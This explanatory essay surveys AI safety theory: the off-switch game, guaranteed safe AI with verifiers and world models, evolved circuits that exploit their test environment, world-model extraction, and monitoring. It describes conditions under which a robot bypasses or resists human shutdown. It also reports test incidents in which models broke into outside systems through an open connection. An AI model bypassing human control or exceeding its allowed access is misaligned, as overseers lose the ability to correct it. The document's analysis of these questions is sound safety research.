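An agent that maximizes almost any goal has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proves that under certain conditions a robot prefers to leave its off switch working.

The robot wants what is best for a human but is unsure how much the human would value some action. It can act immediately, bypassing the human. It can announce the action and wait, so that the human can either allow it or press the switch. Or it can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Let $U$ be the action's value to the human. If the human allows the action exactly when $U$ is at least 0, then waiting is better than the robot's next best option by

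$$\Delta=\min\big\{\mathbf{E}[\max(U,0)],\;\mathbf{E}[\max(-U,0)]\big\}.$$

This is never negative, and it is positive if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. The human's choice gives the robot information about $U$ without penalty.

Suppose a good action is worth 10 and a bad one −20, and that the human makes the wrong choice with some fixed probability. The robot's tolerance for human error then depends on how sure it already is:

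| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of waiting for a human who never errs | Error rate above which the robot acts without waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 8 | 33% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 99.9% | 9.97 | 9.99 | 0.2% |

A robot that keeps learning what people want has less and less reason to let them stop it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot certain of what a human wants will let the human stop it only if the human is perfectly rational. Their example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't give the toddler an off switch.

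The result has several premises about the physical situation:

- The human can tell what the action would do, and the decision to press the switch depends on that judgement.
- The possibilities the robot considers include the human's true preferences, which is the realizability condition again.
- The switch works, the human has time to reach it, and turning the robot off does no harm.
- The robot has no other way to affect the human or the switch.

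The first premise is the most likely to fail. If the human presses the switch at random, waiting is never better than both of the robot's other options. More realistically, the human may judge well but know less than the robot, which is the kind of situation *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) studies. For example, a human who thinks an action is probably harmful will press the switch, even if the robot has just seen evidence that the action is safe. The robot then does better by bypassing the human, unless the human infers from its willingness to wait that the evidence is good.

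*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) works out the robot's choice for any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and finds that it depends on only five statistics. Under this result, a robot built to serve a human has a reason to accept correction as long as its own uncertainty is large compared with the human's tendency to make mistakes. The theorem doesn't establish that anyone has built such a robot, or that the uncertainty will last.

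### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes building AI systems with safety guarantees. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world, and a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the outputs meet the specification in the model, or proves an upper limit on the probability that they don't. The AI can remain a black box because its outputs are used only if they pass verification. One proposed use is a system that designs DNA sequences, which would use a model of how molecules cause disease to prove that the risk from each sequence is below a set limit.

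The most ambitious version of a safety guarantee would derive its world model from the basic laws of physics. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that current theories are completely accurate in some domains, since quantum gravity, for example, seems irrelevant to today's AI systems. The specification could then require the system to stay within those domains. They add that even a perfect theory of physics would not be enough, because whether a molecule is poisonous also depends on facts about human cells.

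For people and other systems too complex to predict, the model can specify a set of possible behaviors, and the verifier must check all of them. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* explains that such a model must be accurate but need not be exact. For example, it may specify only that a temperature stays below 50 degrees. Infra-Bayesian hypotheses also leave details unspecified in this way.

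Weaker assumptions about the physical world make a safety guarantee hold in more situations, but they restrict what the system can do. Suppose a self-driving car needs two seconds to stop. If the model assumes pedestrians can move in any direction at up to 3 metres per second, the car must keep at least 6 metres between its path and any pedestrian. If someone runs at 5 metres per second, the proof no longer applies. Allowing speeds of up to 10 metres per second covers nearly everyone, but the margin grows to 20 metres and the car can hardly use a city street.

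The whole design depends on five premises:

| Premise | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| The model includes every effect that matters for safety | a new molecule acts on a protein that nobody has described |
| The terms in the specification refer to the right things | the system satisfies a measurable stand-in for "harm" while hurting people |
| The hardware runs the program that the verifier checked | heat or radiation changes an instruction in memory |
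| Outputs reach the world only through the verifier | someone leaves a network connection open |
| A backup can take over safely | the car has already left the road |

The first is the most likely to fail in an open-ended setting, because engineers must have thought of everything relevant. The second is the problem of translating goals into a new ontology. If the first fails, a proof about a narrower system may survive. Krentsel and colleagues cite seL4, an operating system kernel with a machine-checked proof, as one of several real systems for which engineers have shown that the program meets its written requirements.

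Dalrymple and colleagues want to monitor the system while it runs and hand control to a simpler backup if observations contradict the model. Another option is to verify only that the backup could still recover from wherever the system will be a step or two from now. The verifier then doesn't have to look far ahead, but the chance of an error still accumulates. A million one-step proofs, each resting on a model with a one-in-a-million chance of error, have the same 63 percent chance of at least one error as a single proof about a million steps. The backup also needs a reachable safe state, so the approach assumes the world has no traps nearby.

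### Physics outside the model

Most computers keep their working data in DRAM chips, which store each bit as electric charge in a capacitor. The capacitors sit in tightly packed rows. If a program reads one row many times in quick succession, charge leaks faster from the neighboring rows, and some bits there can flip before the chip refreshes them.

A proof about an operating system may establish that no program can write to another program's memory. Such a proof normally treats memory cells as independent, so it doesn't limit how often a program can read its own data. But physical cells can affect each other, and repeated reads can change another program's data without any forbidden write. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have compromised formally verified systems through the physical properties of their hardware. They propose using the physics of the devices to prove that basic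 components, such as memory and sensors, meet their specifications. This replaces the assumption of independent cells with a more detailed model of the chip, which may also omit relevant physical effects.

Side effects can also help a system succeed in ways its designers never considered. Bird and Layzell, in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, describe experiments from around 2002 in which a computer evolved circuits from ten transistors. It tested each candidate on real hardware and kept the best to vary further. The aim was an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady signal, in this case at 25,000 cycles per second. Circuits scored higher for strong output as well as for the right frequency.

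Ten of the 20 runs produced working oscillators. Some other circuits scored well without oscillating stably. They amplified radio signals from nearby computers, which they picked up through the metal tracks on the circuit board. The signals were steady enough to score well during the two-thousandths of a second in which the equipment sampled the output. No part of the design was meant to receive radio, and a simulation of the transistors alone would not have included the radio waves.

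Even the real oscillators depended on their surroundings. Some stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. Earlier experiments had produced circuits that worked only while connected to the oscilloscope measuring them. Simulations of the evolved oscillators didn't oscillate, even though they included all the stray electrical effects the researchers expected in the hardware.

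Both cases break the boundary condition. The memory proof leaves out a path from one program to another, and the designers of the oscillator experiment left out a path from the room into the circuit. In September 2026, Anthropic reported in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* that its models had broken into real outside systems during four sets of tests. The test instructions said there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

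### World models inside capable agents

If people can't write down an accurate world model, they might extract one from an AI that already copes well with the world. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that this is possible in a certain class of environments. The agent receives a goal made up of smaller goals, to be reached in sequence or as alternatives. The proof assumes that for every goal with up to $n$ steps, the agent's chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times that of the best possible agent.

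The proof uses the agent's choices as measurements. Suppose we want to know how often pulling a lever opens a door. We ask the agent to pull the lever 100 times, and it can succeed in either of two ways. The door can open at most 60 times, or more than 60 times. The agent's first action has to show which outcome it is attempting, and a competent agent will attempt the likelier one. If we repeat this with thresholds other than 60 and the agent changes its choice at around 70, the door opens on about 70 percent of pulls.

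In general, if $P$ is the true probability of moving from one state to another after some action, the estimate $\hat P$ satisfies

$$|\hat P-P|\;\leq\;\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}} .$$

For $P$ = 0.5 and $\delta$ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.075 for an agent that can handle 101 steps and 0.0075 for one that can handle 10,001. Lowering this limit to one in a million would require goals with more than 500 billion steps. The theorem's guarantee is also weak for rare events. For an event that happens once in 10,000 attempts, the limit at 10,001 steps is 0.00015, which exceeds the event's probability, so the extracted model may leave the event out.

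In an experiment with 20 states and five actions, Richens and colleagues recovered accurate models even from agents that failed completely at some goals, as long as the agents did well on average. They also prove that an agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action doesn't need a world model, and that its policy can be optimal without containing any information about the environment's transition probabilities.

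One proposal is to check an agent's plans using world models extracted from the agent, since these become more accurate as the agent becomes more capable. This link between capability and accuracy would support Dalrymple and colleagues' argument that if an AI can reliably carry out complicated and dangerous plans, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible.

The proof requires the environment to meet several conditions, and the lever example shows why. The agent must see the whole state, including whether the door opened. The lever must work the same way on the hundredth pull as on the first, so the probabilities can't change over time or depend on anything but the current state and action. There must be finitely many states, and the theorem assumes that each can be reached from every other so that the agent can return to the lever after each pull.

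Full observation is unrealistic, and it can't hold for an unknown quantum state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to partial observation. For safety, the premise most likely to fail is that the agent can always return to an earlier state, because this rules out traps. Nobody can measure the risk of a fatal action by having the agent take it repeatedly. A different set of goals might reveal what the agent knows about such actions, for example by making it choose between a fatal risk and a lottery with known odds, but the theorem doesn't cover those goals.

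The result therefore covers only common events that the agent can repeat. Using the extracted model for safety has two further limits. The probabilities don't always determine what causes what, as with the two models of the walker's umbrella and the air pressure, so the model may predict the wrong effects for an intervention that changes the environment. And if the agent is competent only by the standards of its own beliefs, the procedure recovers those beliefs, even where they are false.

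### The dispute over conditions

Supporters of guaranteed safe AI accept that their proofs are about models of the world. They reply that every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world that could be false, and that a written model makes those beliefs explicit, so a regulator can dispute a particular assumption. In *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 plan for a British government research programme, Ammann argues that making assumptions explicit matters more as AI agents write proofs faster than people can read them. A small program can check the proofs, so people can concentrate on auditing the specifications and assumptions.

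Critics think those assumptions are the main danger. Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of symbolic rules, and that nobody could collect enough data about the starting conditions to derive strong guarantees. He gives the example of the Perseverance Mars lander, whose engineers could verify that its software matched its design but had no proof that covered the landing, or even the failure of a transistor. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, supports using verified software but says that some of the biological proposals would require about a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

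Young argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that some of the limits are fundamental, and reports a proof that even simplified versions of the problem of a system checking its own meaning are NP-complete, so no known method solves them quickly in every case. But a designer can choose systems that are easy to verify and reject the others, which weakens this objection to guaranteed safe AI.

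Krentsel and colleagues argue more generally that nobody can certify that the requirement and model gaps are closed in an open, changing world. People often discover what they want only when they see a system do something else. Models also go out of date. A program may run correctly until a driver update reduces the memory available to it, and a proof that data will survive a crash may rest on a false assumption about how a disk saves data. Krentsel and colleagues recommend using evidence from deployment to keep revising the requirements and the model, with people making the important judgements.

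The two sides agree about the logic but disagree about how much of the total risk comes from assumptions that someone has written down. If engineers list ten assumptions and think each has at most a 0.1 percent chance of being false, those assumptions together add at most 1 percentage point to the risk. Nobody would have thought to list an assumption that ruled out the evolved radio. Writing assumptions down helps people find errors in the ones they have considered, but a list's length is not evidence that it is complete.

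Testing has the opposite weakness. A test takes place in the real world, so it includes physics that nobody has thought of, but only under the conditions of the test. The evolved circuits passed their tests because the laboratory provided the conditions they depended on. Ruling out rare failures also takes many trials. A system that fails on average once in a million independent trials has a 37 percent chance of completing a million without failing. Ruling out that failure rate with 95 percent confidence takes about three million trials without a failure. Dalrymple and colleagues add that the environment may change in response to the system, as when drivers get used to self-driving cars and become more aggressive around them.

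The case for proofs is strongest where people build the environment to match the model, as they do with computer hardware. The British programme has moved in this direction, and its first applications are in cybersecurity. It originally planned to show that AI could work under mathematical guarantees in important industries, and so build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verified gatekeeper. Ammann now considers timely international agreement less likely. The programme has also stopped funding a separate machine-learning effort because its leaders expected AI companies to develop many of the necessary capabilities anyway, according to an interview published by ARIA (2025), the agency that runs the programme.

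Both sides support monitoring. When a guarantee is conditional, engineers can monitor whether its conditions hold, although one reader of *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* objected that monitoring would be pointless if the guarantee were real. *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (2026) recommends checking while a robot runs that its observations are recent, its model still applies and its backup is still feasible. A separate safety filter, with its own assumptions, then accepts, changes or rejects each proposed action. This can catch a model that is becoming outdated, but it can't prevent an accident that is the first sign of an error.
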